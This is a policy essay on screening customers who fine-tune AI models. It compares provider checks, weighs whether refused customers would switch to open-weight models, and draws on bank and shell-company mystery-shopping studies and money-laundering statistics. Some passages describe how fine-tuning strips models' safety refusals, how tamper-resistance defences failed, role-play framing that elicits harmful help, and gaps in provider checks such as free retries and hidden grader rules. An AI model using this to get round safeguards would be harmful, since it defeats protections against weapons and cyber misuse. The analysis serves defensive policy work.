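GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the newest OpenAI model available for fine-tuning. Microsoft declared reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 generally available in May 2026, but customers must request an invitation from their Microsoft account team. Microsoft was already selling GPT-5.5 by June 2026, and OpenAI will remove GPT-5 from its own API on 11 December.

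Google has let customers fine-tune models much closer to its best than Amazon has. In a November 2025 comparison of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, listed supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's flagship. By July 2026, the sample code in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* used Gemini 3.5 Flash. That model is behind Google's best, because Flash models are smaller and cheaper than Pro models and Google has since released a newer generation.

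Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, was the only Claude model that the Future of Life Institute listed for fine-tuning through Amazon. Sawers reported in May 2026 that Amazon was still selling Claude fine-tuning but did not name the model. If it is still Claude 3 Haiku, customers are fine-tuning a model more than two years old, while Anthropic's own range now extends beyond Claude Sonnet 5.5.

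### What these sellers check

Google's fine-tuning instructions do not include a separate check of the customer's identity or purpose. A customer with a Google Cloud project chooses a model, uploads a dataset and starts the job. The Future of Life Institute noted that Google and Amazon had safety mitigations for fine-tuning, but did not say how well they worked.

Google's service seems to use a gentler kind of training. The customer sets an "adapter size", which controls how many weights the job can train, much as in LoRA. This may limit accidental damage to the model's refusals, though Guo and colleagues' results suggest the protection weakens as datasets grow. Google recommends at least 100 to 500 examples.

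Microsoft has published more about its automated checks. Its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, describes how Microsoft scans training data for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and unfairness. If the scan finds content above a set severity, the job fails. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the finished model and blocks its deployment if too many answers are harmful. Customers can't change the thresholds.

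Microsoft's checks resemble OpenAI's and share some of their weaknesses. The four categories they cover don't include weapons or hacking. Microsoft also tells customers which categories they failed and doesn't charge them for the failed job. This is fair to an honest company with a messy dataset, but it also lets a malicious customer try again for free.

Reinforcement fine-tuning may become harder to inspect. Microsoft has been testing graders that send the model's answers to a remote server for scoring. If the customer runs that server, Microsoft could see the scores but not necessarily the rules used to produce them. Microsoft would depend more on testing the finished model and on knowing who the customer is.

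Microsoft's invitation requirement for GPT-5 is the closest these services come to due diligence. An account team probably knows more about a customer's business than an automated identity check would reveal. But Microsoft doesn't say how it chooses customers, and it may be rationing computing power or favouring large accounts rather than assessing risk.

### Limiting access by not selling it

A company that stops selling fine-tuning no longer has to decide which customers are trustworthy. Malicious customers can't use a false identity to get access, and nobody has to submit a passport. But every legitimate customer also loses access, and the harm depends on how many of them need fine-tuning.

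OpenAI's explanation implies that few do, now that prompting works so well. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells AI monitoring tools, told Sawers that most businesses have moved to improving the prompts, tools and tests around a model, but that a small group, including the coding companies Cursor and Cognition, is training models more than ever. If demand for fine-tuning is concentrated in a few dozen established companies, a provider could vet them individually, which would be much easier than screening the thousands of organisations that used OpenAI's service in its first year.

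Companies can also keep selling fine-tuning but hold back their best models, and most current offers have this effect. GPT-4.1 is about 20 months old and GPT-5 about 16, while the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average. A malicious customer refused access to either could probably do better by fine-tuning a recent open-weight model, on their own machines or through a hosted training service. A closed model could keep its lead for longer in a particular field, such as biology. Even so, strict identity checks for training GPT-4.1 would be hard to justify by weapons risk. The case for checks is stronger for Google's recent Gemini models, which customers can apparently train without any.

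## Tinker and open-weight models: what a refused customer can use instead

A customer whom OpenAI refused in 2025, or shut out when it began closing its fine-tuning service, could take the same data to Thinking Machines. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded the start-up in February 2025, and in October it launched Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open-weight models. Those models are weaker than the best closed ones, but Tinker's customers have more control over training and can keep the trained model. If Tinker is good enough for most malicious customers, screening at closed providers will mainly send them elsewhere.

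### What Tinker's customers control

OpenAI ran the training on data its customers uploaded, whereas Tinker's customers write the training program themselves and Thinking Machines supplies and manages the computers. The program mainly uses one operation that runs the model on a batch of examples and calculates how each trainable weight should change, and another that generates answers from the model. Customers can use these operations for supervised or reinforcement fine-tuning, or to invent a new method.

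Fine-tuning on Tinker takes less skill than doing everything alone. Developers normally have to make their code run across many graphics chips, which SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025) describes as highly specialised work. On Tinker, they write a simple script and the service adapts it to run on those chips. Tinker also uses LoRA, a lighter training method, so many customers can share the same machines. TrustList's *Inkling 2 Small* lists training prices from $1.50 per million tokens (words or parts of words) for Thinking Machines' newest model. One pass through about 750,000 words would cost roughly that much.

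The extra control probably makes jobs harder for Thinking Machines to inspect. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer's own program can score the model's answers, and Microsoft would have the same problem if graders ran on a customer's server.

Customers can also export the trained weights, download them, merge them into a standalone model and publish it on Hugging Face, according to Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints*. Thinking Machines can't monitor or switch off a model once a customer has downloaded it, so it has to make any checks before then.

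Many who use this freedom are researchers. The company's examples at launch included a Princeton group training models to prove theorems and a Stanford group working on chemistry. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, was using Tinker for experiments on AI control, or ways to keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. The company also has commercial customers, such as the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, according to Fortune (2026).

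### From a waiting list to open sign-up

Tinker began as a private beta with a waiting list. BGR's *Tinker Is Thinking Machines Lab's First AI Product* described the service as open to approved users, but the launch announcement gave no criteria for approval. The waiting list may have existed only because computing capacity was limited, though the company could still have reviewed applicants before granting access.

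Thinking Machines dropped the waiting list on 12 December 2025, after little more than two months, and announced in *Tinker* that "Everybody can use Tinker now". On the same day it added Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model with a trillion weights and the largest model on the service at the time. OpenAI, by contrast, had asked customers for an identity document before letting them fine-tune a reasoning model.

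Thinking Machines' current rules rely heavily on what customers say about themselves. Its *Service Terms of Use* (2026) require customers to give accurate account information and forbid them to hide their identity. Customers also confirm that they are not on a sanctions list or in a prohibited country, and that no sanctioned party owns half or more of them. A bank would have to verify much of this. The terms don't require an identity document, a company registration or a statement of purpose, though Thinking Machines could ask for any of these at sign-up.

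The company has more power after a customer joins. It may review what customers do, by hand or automatically, and suspend them at once if their use creates a security risk or breaks the rules. But it accepts no duty to monitor customers, so the protection depends on how often it reviews their use and whether it does so before they download the weights.

The rules are stricter for some honest customers. They may not upload health or financial information, so a hospital that wanted to train a model on patient notes would presumably need a separate agreement. Large customers can negotiate one, which may involve more due diligence than an individual faces when signing up online.

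### Inkling: weights for anyone to download

In July 2026 Thinking Machines released its own model, Inkling, which has 975 billion weights and uses 41 billion of them at a time, according to the company's *Inkling* (2026). Customers could fine-tune it on Tinker from the first day, or download the full weights from Hugging Face and fine-tune it elsewhere. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* reported that the company acknowledged Inkling was not the strongest model available, but that the company was betting businesses cared more about customising a model.

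People who download Inkling agree to Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which prohibits using the model to help make mass-casualty weapons or malicious code. It also prohibits removing the model's safeguards for any prohibited use. These rules may matter to a company with lawyers, but they're unlikely to stop a criminal who fine-tunes the model on a private machine.

Thinking Machines wrote that refusals can't be treated as a durable safeguard once the weights are public, so it tested versions of Inkling trained to comply with harmful requests. Four outside organisations also tested the original model, and none found that it would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. In *Inkling-NVFP4*, its description of the model for developers, Thinking Machines reports that Inkling occasionally helps with harmful topics when a user frames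 the request as role-play or asks indirectly, so some people could misuse it without fine-tuning.

Thinking Machines was more cautious with its next model, Inkling 2 Small. When it introduced the model on 5 November 2026, it offered fine-tuning on Tinker but kept the weights closed. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) set out a plan to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing. The company regards hosted fine-tuning as a stage between ordinary API access and open weights, because it can still monitor customers and cut them off. Customer screening could do some good at that stage, but little once the weights are public.

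### The displacement argument

The argument against screening at closed providers has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model.
2. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the best closed ones.
3. A malicious customer whom a closed provider refuses will switch to an open-weight model.
4. So screening at closed providers protects only the difference between the two.

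The first premise is true, but "suitable hardware" can mean far more than a desktop computer. The full version of Inkling has 975 billion weights at two bytes each, so the model alone fills nearly two terabytes of memory. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* also lists a compressed version, and Inkling-Small has only 276 billion weights. A customer can rent the machines, subject to whatever checks the seller makes, or use a hosted service like Tinker, which manages the hardware.

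Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, and on that estimate the second premise holds on average. But the gap varies a great deal depending on the task and the closed model. In July 2026, Thinking Machines compared Inkling with five other open-weight models and three closed ones.

| Test | Inkling | Best open-weight model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
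| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 87.2% | 91.1% (Kimi K2.6) | 94.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.6 Sol) |
| HLE, text only (very hard academic questions) | 29.7% | 40.1% (GLM 5.2) | 53.3% (Claude Fable 5) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 54.3% | 62.1% (GLM 5.2) | 80.0% (Claude Fable 5) |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (computer tasks) | 63.8% | 82.7% (GLM 5.2) | 89.5% (GPT 5.6 Sol) |

On the programming test, GLM 5.2 was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5, nearly level with GPT 5.6 Sol, and eight points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Screening programmers might therefore keep a much stronger model from refused customers at one closed provider but make no difference at another, even in the same month. These are general tests, so the gap in dangerous abilities may be larger or smaller.

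Open models have improved since then. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 31 on Artificial Analysis' overall index, 18 points more than the Inkling-Small model previewed in July, and matched Google's closed Gemini 3.8 Flash (*Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). That weakens the case for strict checks on customers who fine-tune Google's Flash models, though not necessarily its larger Pro models.

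Artificial Analysis expected Inkling 2 Small to become the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China, which implies that some Chinese open-weight models score higher. An American or European screening law could bind domestic providers, but it couldn't recall weights that a Chinese company had already published.

It is much less certain how many refused customers would switch, as the third premise assumes. Switching between hosted services can be very easy. Twinkle, a training service on the Chinese model-hosting site ModelScope, accepts programs written for Tinker, so a customer whom Thinking Machines had banned might have to change little more than a server address, an access key and the choice of model. Someone who knows how to fine-tune and has a serious plan would probably make the effort. A curious teenager might not, but one who gives up that easily probably posed little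 threat.

The conclusion also depends on whether the argument is applied to one provider or to all of them. A single provider deciding whether to screen can't control which models are available elsewhere. But every provider can reason this way, and together they create the supply that each one cites. Thinking Machines partly justified publishing Inkling by noting that people could already download models at least as strong. The company accepts that such a finding is "important but not sufficient", and it also considered whether Inkling would make dangerous abilities easier to use. If every developer justified releasing a slightly better model by citing those already available, the risk could grow a lot even if no single release seemed to add much.

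### What attackers used in late 2026

Some of the best evidence on switching comes from the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre, which on 24 November 2026 reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Attackers were using professional security-testing software together with cheap, capable open models or access from illegal API resellers. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), organisations in several sectors had reported incidents.

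The attackers' use of open models directly supports the displacement argument, because it gave them AI help that was good enough for real attacks without having to satisfy any closed provider. The NCSC found that they exploited no new kinds of weakness and gained no ability that a typical attacker lacked. AI made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. A model four months behind the best may be nearly as useful for such attacks.

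An attacker who buys access from a reseller doesn't have to pass the provider's identity check, because the account belongs to someone else. Thinking Machines forbids customers to sell their account keys without permission, but it would have to detect a sale to enforce the rule, and that depends more on monitoring than on screening. A provider might notice one account sending requests from many places, or an account whose use doesn't fit the customer's stated business.

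The trade also suggests that closed models are still useful to criminals. If open models did everything attackers wanted, fewer attackers would pay resellers, assuming the resellers mainly sell access to closed models. Some attackers may just want to avoid running a large model themselves. Martin's report doesn't mention fine-tuning, so the attackers may have used the models without fine-tuning them, and stricter checks on fine-tuning customers might not have affected them.

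### What a few months' lead protects

The value of a four-month lead depends on what the closed model can do in those months. Its lead in one dangerous ability can be much larger than the average across many tests. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. Keeping malicious customers away from a model like that for even a few months could prevent serious harm, while the same checks on a model that writes slightly better phishing emails would achieve much less.

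Delay is most useful when defenders can use the time to prepare. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Mythos Preview for this purpose, and Thinking Machines wants to stage its own releases for similar reasons. Defenders can fine-tune models too. The winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, trained one to find and fix software flaws. A rule that made fine-tuning much harder for such teams would keep them from making full use of the delay it created.

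Software companies do seem to be using the time. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes the head of the NCSC as saying that major technology providers were repairing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the project that maintains Linux, the free operating system behind much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in a month. At that pace, companies can fix many flaws in four months. But publishing a fix doesn't protect an organisation that never installs it, and the NCSC's warnings were largely about organisations that neglect basic security measures.

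A short delay helps defenders less in biology, though postponing the danger still has some value. A hospital can install a software update overnight, but a country can't develop a vaccine, build stockpiles and train laboratory staff in four months. Screening biology customers therefore makes most sense if the closed model's lead in that field is much longer than average.

A lack of skill or hardware also deters some people, but hosted services are reducing both obstacles. The Decoder reports that users can fine-tune Inkling-Small in a web browser, which might be manageable for someone who could never set up a cluster of graphics chips. This is an argument for including services like Tinker in any screening rule, even though the models they train are free to download, because a check could stop people who can't do the training on their own. It would not stop an expert, and it would add a burden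 for the academic groups that Tinker was built to serve.

### Whether developers can make weights resist tampering

Displacement would matter much less if developers could publish models whose refusals survived fine-tuning, because refused customers couldn't easily make those models dangerous. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences, most of which alter the safety training to try to make it harder to undo.

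In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well such defences work by subjecting 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning on harmless data. Another model then scored each model's answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to answers that were compliant, specific and convincing. For each combination of model and method, they tried 40 training set-ups and kept the most harmful result. They counted only models that lost at most a tenth of their score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

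That last condition makes the test more realistic than many earlier ones, because careless tampering can remove a model's refusals but also most of its knowledge. Without the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. An attacker needs some skill, or many attempts, to remove the refusals and keep the model useful.

With the limit in place, all 21 models still failed, each with a worst result above 0.74. The undefended models with seven or eight billion weights all reached 0.86 to 0.90. Larger models did no better in a smaller set of tests, where Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93. The main results come from models far smaller than Inkling, but they don't suggest that size alone protects a model.

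The defences mostly failed too. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against tampering. The most successful defence lowered the worst score by 0.12. But even before any tampering, that hardened model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the ordinary one, a loss few developers would accept. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

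Some defences did better against a weaker attacker. When the researchers limited training to 64 steps and made only 2% of the data harmful, one carefully adjusted defence cut the score for Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but for a Llama model only from 0.56 to 0.41. A company that hosts fine-tuning can impose limits like these by filtering data and capping job length, so hardened models may help closed providers more than they help anyone who publishes weights.

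Hossain and colleagues tested only defences that try to preserve refusals. Developers could instead keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. Thinking Machines thinks this might work in biology, where much of the danger lies in specific protocols and experimental results that a model learns from particular documents. In early studies, removing such documents before pre-training made models worse at dangerous tasks and left unrelated abilities intact. A capable model might still work out some of what is missing, and a customer who had the documents could train the model on them. A trained biologist might be able to find the right documents without much trouble, though a novice would struggle.

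## Mystery-shopping tests of know-your-customer rules

A screening rule works only if firms carry out the checks. AI companies have too short a record to show how they would behave, but banks have had to identify their customers for decades. Few firms would admit in a survey to breaking the rules. Three political scientists, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, instead posed as customers, approached thousands of firms and recorded which documents each one asked for.

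### Shopping for an anonymous company

The tests began with firms that set up shell companies. A shell company has no real business, but it can hold a bank account or own a house. Most people who use one have a legal purpose, but criminals use them too, because police who trace stolen money to a shell company can get no further if nobody recorded who owns it. FATF's international standard therefore requires that authorities be able to find the real owner, which in practice means that the firms selling the companies have to collect proof of identity.

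In 2012 Findley, Nielson and Sharman published *Global Shell Games*, a report on 7,466 emails they had sent to 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries. They posed as 21 invented consultants, each of whom wanted to set up a company to reduce tax, limit legal liability and keep business confidential. Each consultant asked what this would cost and which identity documents the firm needed.

The researchers varied the consultant's background. The low-risk customer came from one of eight rich countries with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. The corruption-risk customer came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea and worked in government procurement. The terrorism-risk customer was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other emails kept the low-risk customer but cited the rules, mentioned penalties or offered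 to pay extra for confidentiality. The researchers randomly assigned the emails to firms, so a large difference between the replies to two emails almost certainly comes from the emails, not the firms.

A reply counted as compliant if the firm asked for a notarised or certified copy of a government photo identity document, and as partly compliant if it asked for weaker proof, such as an ordinary scan. It counted as non-compliant if the firm would set up the company without any identity document. The researchers counted refusals and non-responses separately.

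Of all the replies, 48% broke the identification rules, including 22% that asked for no identity document. The other rule-breaking replies asked for some identification. The table shows results for the international sample, almost all of it firms outside the United States, as shares of emails sent.

| Email | No document needed | Weaker proof | Certified document | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
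| Low risk | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |
| Cites FATF's rules | 9.0% | 16.4% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 48.6% |
| Mentions penalties | 7.6% | 19.3% | 15.9% | 7.6% | 49.6% |
| Offers extra payment | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |

The terrorism-risk customer received fewer offers of an anonymous company than the low-risk customer, but the corruption-risk customer received as many as the low-risk customer. One firm told a terrorism-risk customer that it could register the company anonymously for an extra $25.

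Firms asked the corruption-risk customer for certified documents less often than the low-risk customer, which especially worried Findley and colleagues because the rules call for closer checks on risky customers. Much of the drop came from firms not replying at all. Among the firms that replied, 34% asked the low-risk customer for certified documents, compared with 33% for the corruption-risk customer and 37% for the terrorism-risk customer. Firms seem to have checked all three about equally when they replied, but to have ignored the risky ones more often.

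### Better compliance in tax havens

Findley and colleagues also calculated how many firms a customer would have to approach, on average, before one offered to set up a company without requiring an identity document. They called this the "Dodgy Shopping Count". It was 25.2 in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 7.8 in rich ones. No firm they approached in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas made such an offer.

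The United States did particularly badly. Only 10 of the 1,722 firms in the separate American sample asked for notarised documents, and 41.5% of the replies included no request for documents. But the United States did not license or regulate these firms, so many of them were ignoring an international standard that no domestic authority enforced. Several countries that did regulate such firms had near-perfect records.

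*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) suggests that tax havens comply because they are small, depend heavily on selling companies and fear being blacklisted by FATF. This is encouraging for customer screening, since it implies that firms will do the checks if someone enforces them. But the comparison between countries is weaker evidence than the comparison between emails, because the researchers couldn't assign firms to countries at random.

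A country's laws were a poor guide to what its firms did. Allred and colleagues compared firms' behaviour with the grades FATF had given their countries for three relevant standards. The grades on company ownership explained less than 4% of the variation in firms' compliance, and the grades on the other two standards explained almost none.

The average success rate also matters less to a criminal than the number of firms available, because a criminal can try several. If 8.4% of approaches succeed, as in the international sample, and each firm decides independently, a customer who tries three firms has a 23% chance of at least one anonymous offer. Trying 12 raises the chance to 65%. Few companies sell fine-tuning of closed models, which limits repeated attempts unless the customer would settle for an open-weight model.

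### Telling firms about the rules

When Allred and colleagues later surveyed the firms, roughly 70% were unaware of the global standards. But citing FATF's rules in the email made no significant difference to compliance overall, and neither did adding a warning about penalties or an appeal to do what reputable businesses do.

Tax havens were an exception. When the email mentioned penalties, the share of firms there that asked for certified documents fell from 39.8% to 23.6%, while the share that did not reply rose from 34.8% to 45.3%. Some firms that would otherwise have checked the customer probably chose not to reply. The appeal to good conduct raised outright refusals from 5.7% to 14.5%.

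These emails were an odd way to learn about a rule, because the sender explaining it also wanted to disclose as little as possible. Training from a regulator might work better. In the United States, mentioning a more familiar enforcer, the Internal Revenue Service (the tax authority), cut offers of an anonymous company from 11.1% of emails to 7.6%.

When shoppers offered extra money, fewer firms asked for certified documents, but fewer also offered an anonymous company. The second drop was small enough to be due to chance.

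### Asking banks for accounts

Company-formation firms are often small and lightly regulated, so tests of them may reveal little about large companies with compliance departments. In *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested banks, which face much stricter supervision. Some of the world's largest banks had already paid multi-billion-dollar fines over money laundering and other offences.

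Lying to a bank in writing can be a crime, so this time the researchers used real companies. They set out to form a dozen around the world, all owned by one of the researchers. They described that researcher's actual consulting work to the banks but did not tell them that the inquiries were part of a study. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), an earlier draft of the study, describes 15,563 emails sent to about 5,000 banks, including every bank headquarters on the list kept by SWIFT, the network behind international transfers.

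Companies from Australia and New Zealand served as the low-risk comparison. Others came from the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles, both tax havens, or from Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh, which have reputations for corruption. The researchers used a trust and a company still in formation in Pakistan to signal a terrorism risk. Some emails also cited the rules or said the owner insisted on secrecy. The stated business revenue, again chosen at random, was more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million.

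Banks replied to 22.7% of the emails. The researchers counted a reply as compliant if the bank wanted proof of the beneficial owner's identity, and as non-compliant if it would open the account without that. Many firms asked for a passport but still failed this test. About a third of the replies that requested identity documents, from banks and the other firms in the study, didn't say the documents had to be the owner's, so the assistant who wrote the email could have sent their own. OpenAI's published requirements may leave the same gap.

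Banks were more likely to refuse or ignore the Pakistani applicants and those who insisted on secrecy. Otherwise, the warning signs made little difference. Banks did not demand better proof of ownership from riskier applicants, and companies from tax havens received fewer compliant replies than those from Australia and New Zealand. Revenue had no significant effect either. When the researchers asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict the results, the scholars expected banks to be highly sensitive to risk.

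The draft called banks "remarkably insensitive to risk". The abstract that Findley, Nielson and Sharman published with their replication data describes banks as moderately responsive to risk, but the effects as small. This milder wording seems fairer, since banks did react to the most obvious dangers. They mostly did so by turning the customer away, whereas under the risk-based approach they are supposed to check such customers more closely.

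### Why banks reacted so little

Findley and colleagues tested three explanations. In a standard economic model, a bank weighs risk against reward, so it should be less willing to accept a suspicious customer and more willing to accept a rich one. Risk had only a small effect and revenue had none, which counts against this model. The results also count against the more cynical idea that banks knowingly accept dirty money for the fees, because such banks should have preferred the customer with $30 million.

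Behavioural economics, which allows for biases in how people judge risks and rewards, fits some of the results but in some cases predicts larger effects than the researchers found.

They favour the explanation that banks follow routines, or "organizational scripts". An employee who receives an inquiry sends the usual list of required documents, whoever is asking. Many of the replies looked like templates. A bank can write "ask for a passport" into a manual much more easily than it can write down how to judge whether a stranger's consulting business is suspicious.

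The results for intermediaries, firms that set up companies and help them get bank accounts, don't fit this explanation well. The researchers also approached about 7,000 of these firms. The 2021 draft predicted that they would rely less on routines and react more to risk than banks, because some consist of a single person. They reacted even less than banks. Ordinary self-interest could explain that, since regulators rarely punish intermediaries. Routine may still be the best explanation for banks, but the experiment gives it only tentative support.

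### A decade later

The researchers repeated the company-formation test in 2020–21 with about 5,400 new emails. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that offers of an anonymous company rose from 8.7% of emails to 10%, while requests for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Refusals improved, rising from 10.5% to 14.5%.

The two rounds used different pools of firms because the second search was more thorough and some firms had closed or entered the business in between. Those differences could explain the apparent decline, but there is no sign of the improvement that a decade of stricter rules was supposed to bring.

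Public registers of company owners were one of the main reforms in those years, but Findley and colleagues point out that companies didn't have to prove what they reported. Britain's register listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Thinking Machines' terms for Tinker have a similar weakness because they rely on customers' own statements.

David Lewis, FATF's executive secretary, described the same problem in 2019. He said there was "a 100% failure rate" in the preventive measures expected of banks, and complained that the work too often became a "tick-box process".

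### Emails, silence and real accounts

A firm that makes an offer by email may still refuse the customer later. This probably matters little for company-formation firms. In an earlier test, Sharman followed 45 firms to the final step and bought companies from three of them, and Allred and colleagues report that none changed its answer. Banks may be different, because the employee who answers a first inquiry could send everyone the same list and leave the risk assessment to a colleague who sees the full application. The bank experiment is therefore better evidence about how banks respond to a first inquiry than about who ends up with an account.

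Inspections of British banks suggest that the problem continues after first contact. According to Findley and colleagues, Britain's financial regulator reported in 2011 that more than half of the banks it surveyed had failed to carry out the extra checks required for high-risk customers. Some staff excused this by saying a customer was "very nice".

Silence is harder to interpret. A firm that ignores a suspicious email has in effect refused the customer, but most of the silence was not a response to risk. When the researchers sent a harmless follow-up to the company-formation firms that had never replied, more than 90% ignored it too. About 75% of banks had ignored a similarly harmless question before the bank experiment.

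But some of the firms that didn't reply were screening out risky customers. The low-risk and terrorism-risk emails went to similar firms, and 45% ignored the first while 58% ignored the second. That implies that roughly a quarter of the firms that would have answered a low-risk customer ignored the terrorism-risk one. For the corruption-risk customer, the share was about a sixth. Firms were therefore more sensitive to risk than their replies alone suggest, though still not in the way the rules are meant to make them.

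The experiments also can't show how many criminals the checks catch, because the people who applied to the banks were honest academics with unusual paperwork, and rejecting them prevented no crime. Estimating how much criminal money the rules intercept would require other evidence.

### Putting customers in the right tier

A tiered scheme for fine-tuning works only if someone puts each customer in the right tier. The bank experiment suggests that staff do this badly when they rely on their impression of the customer, even when the warning signs come from regulators' manuals. The results from tax havens suggest that firms can apply a fixed requirement fairly reliably when someone enforces it.

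This gives providers another reason to base their tiers on facts that staff or software can look up, such as which model the customer wants to train and whether they can download the weights. If every customer who trains the most capable model must show who controls their organisation, a tired employee has little discretion to skip the check. But malicious customers can learn the thresholds and stay just below them.

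Reviewers would still have to use some judgement, especially in the top tier, where they must decide whether a small biology start-up is genuine. The banks' behaviour suggests that reviewers may turn such customers away because refusing is quicker than investigating. To prevent this, a provider could require reviewers to ask for specific further evidence before refusing anyone, and to record their reasons.

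AI companies have an advantage over the firms in these experiments because they can use software to ask every applicant for the same documents. An applicant then can't avoid showing a passport by making a good impression. But an automated identity check doesn't assess an applicant's risk unless it is designed to.

Regulators or providers could also test fine-tuning services by sending in mystery shoppers with randomly varied employers, countries and stated purposes, to see whether riskier applicants face closer checks. Because there are so few providers, testers would need to send each one many applications to get a reliable result. They should pursue each application until the provider refuses it or lets them start a harmless training job, which would avoid the main uncertainty in the bank experiment.

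## How much crime anti-money-laundering rules stop, and at what cost

Money laundering means disguising the criminal origin of money so that the criminal can spend or invest it safely. Governments make banks identify their customers partly to make this harder, which they hope will make crime less profitable. The mystery-shopping tests showed that many firms do these checks badly, but how well firms do the checks is not a reliable measure of how many criminals the checks catch or deter.

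Pol (2020), *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, is the best-known attempt to add up the results of anti-money-laundering rules. It concluded that the rules have an impact of less than 0.1% on criminal finances, and that complying with them costs over a hundred times what the authorities recover. Customer screening in AI would be hard to defend if it were likely to do as badly.

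### How Pol reaches 0.1%

The calculation is short. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a post on an economics blog, quotes the main figures.

1. Criminals generate an estimated $3 trillion a year.
2. The authorities intercept about $3 billion of it, which is 0.1%.
3. Banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion a year on compliance, over 100 times the amount intercepted.
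4. Regulators fine businesses another $8 billion a year, so they take more from the firms that have to apply the rules than from criminals.

The $3 trillion is the least certain of these figures, because nobody can observe criminal income directly. It looks like an update of a United Nations estimate. *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011), from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, put criminal proceeds at 3.6% of the world's economic output. World output was about $80 trillion in 2017, and 3.6% of that is $2.9 trillion.

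Pol's references on compliance costs include surveys by LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which both sell compliance products and so have some interest in publicising the expense. Pol's total may also be too high. *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024) cites a LexisNexis survey that put the worldwide cost to financial institutions at $214 billion in 2020 and $274 billion in 2022. The 2020 figure would make the ratio of cost to money recovered about 70 to one. The survey covers all compliance work on financial crime, so institutions would spend some of that money even without AML rules.

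Pol warns that the data are poorly validated and the methods inconsistent, so the findings "cannot be definitive". But even if compliance cost half as much as Pol estimates and the authorities recovered twice as much, the rules would still cost 25 times what they brought in.

A bigger problem is the use of "impact" for Pol's figure, which is the share of criminal money that the authorities take. That share equals the rules' whole effect on criminal finances only if the rules neither prevent crime nor make laundering more expensive.

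### The UN and European estimates

UNODC and Europol, the EU's police agency, made similar calculations and got somewhat different answers. UNODC divided the $3.1 billion that authorities had seized in money-laundering cases by an estimated $1.6 trillion laundered in 2009. Europol's *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016) surveyed national asset recovery offices and compared their results with an outside estimate of income from illegal markets.

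| Place and period | Money taken | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, about 2010 | $3.1 billion seized | $1.6 trillion laundered | 0.2% |
| EU, 2010–14 | €2.4 billion a year seized or frozen | €110 billion a year from illegal markets | 2.2% |
| EU, 2010–14 | €1.2 billion a year confiscated | €110 billion a year from illegal markets | 1.1% |
| World, Pol's estimate | $3 billion a year intercepted | $3 trillion a year in criminal funds | 0.1% |

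Authorities seize or freeze assets provisionally and confiscate them after a court's final decision. Europol estimated that about half of what they seize is eventually confiscated, so the world figure in the first row would be even lower if it counted only confiscated money.

The EU rate for confiscation is more than five times the UN's rate for seizures, but this may be mostly because Europol's estimate of criminal proceeds is lower, rather than because European police are much better at finding the money. Europol's estimate of €110 billion is 0.9% of the EU's economic output, whereas the UN put criminal proceeds at 3.6% of the world's. If European criminals also earned 3.6%, the share confiscated would fall from 1.1% to less than 0.3%.

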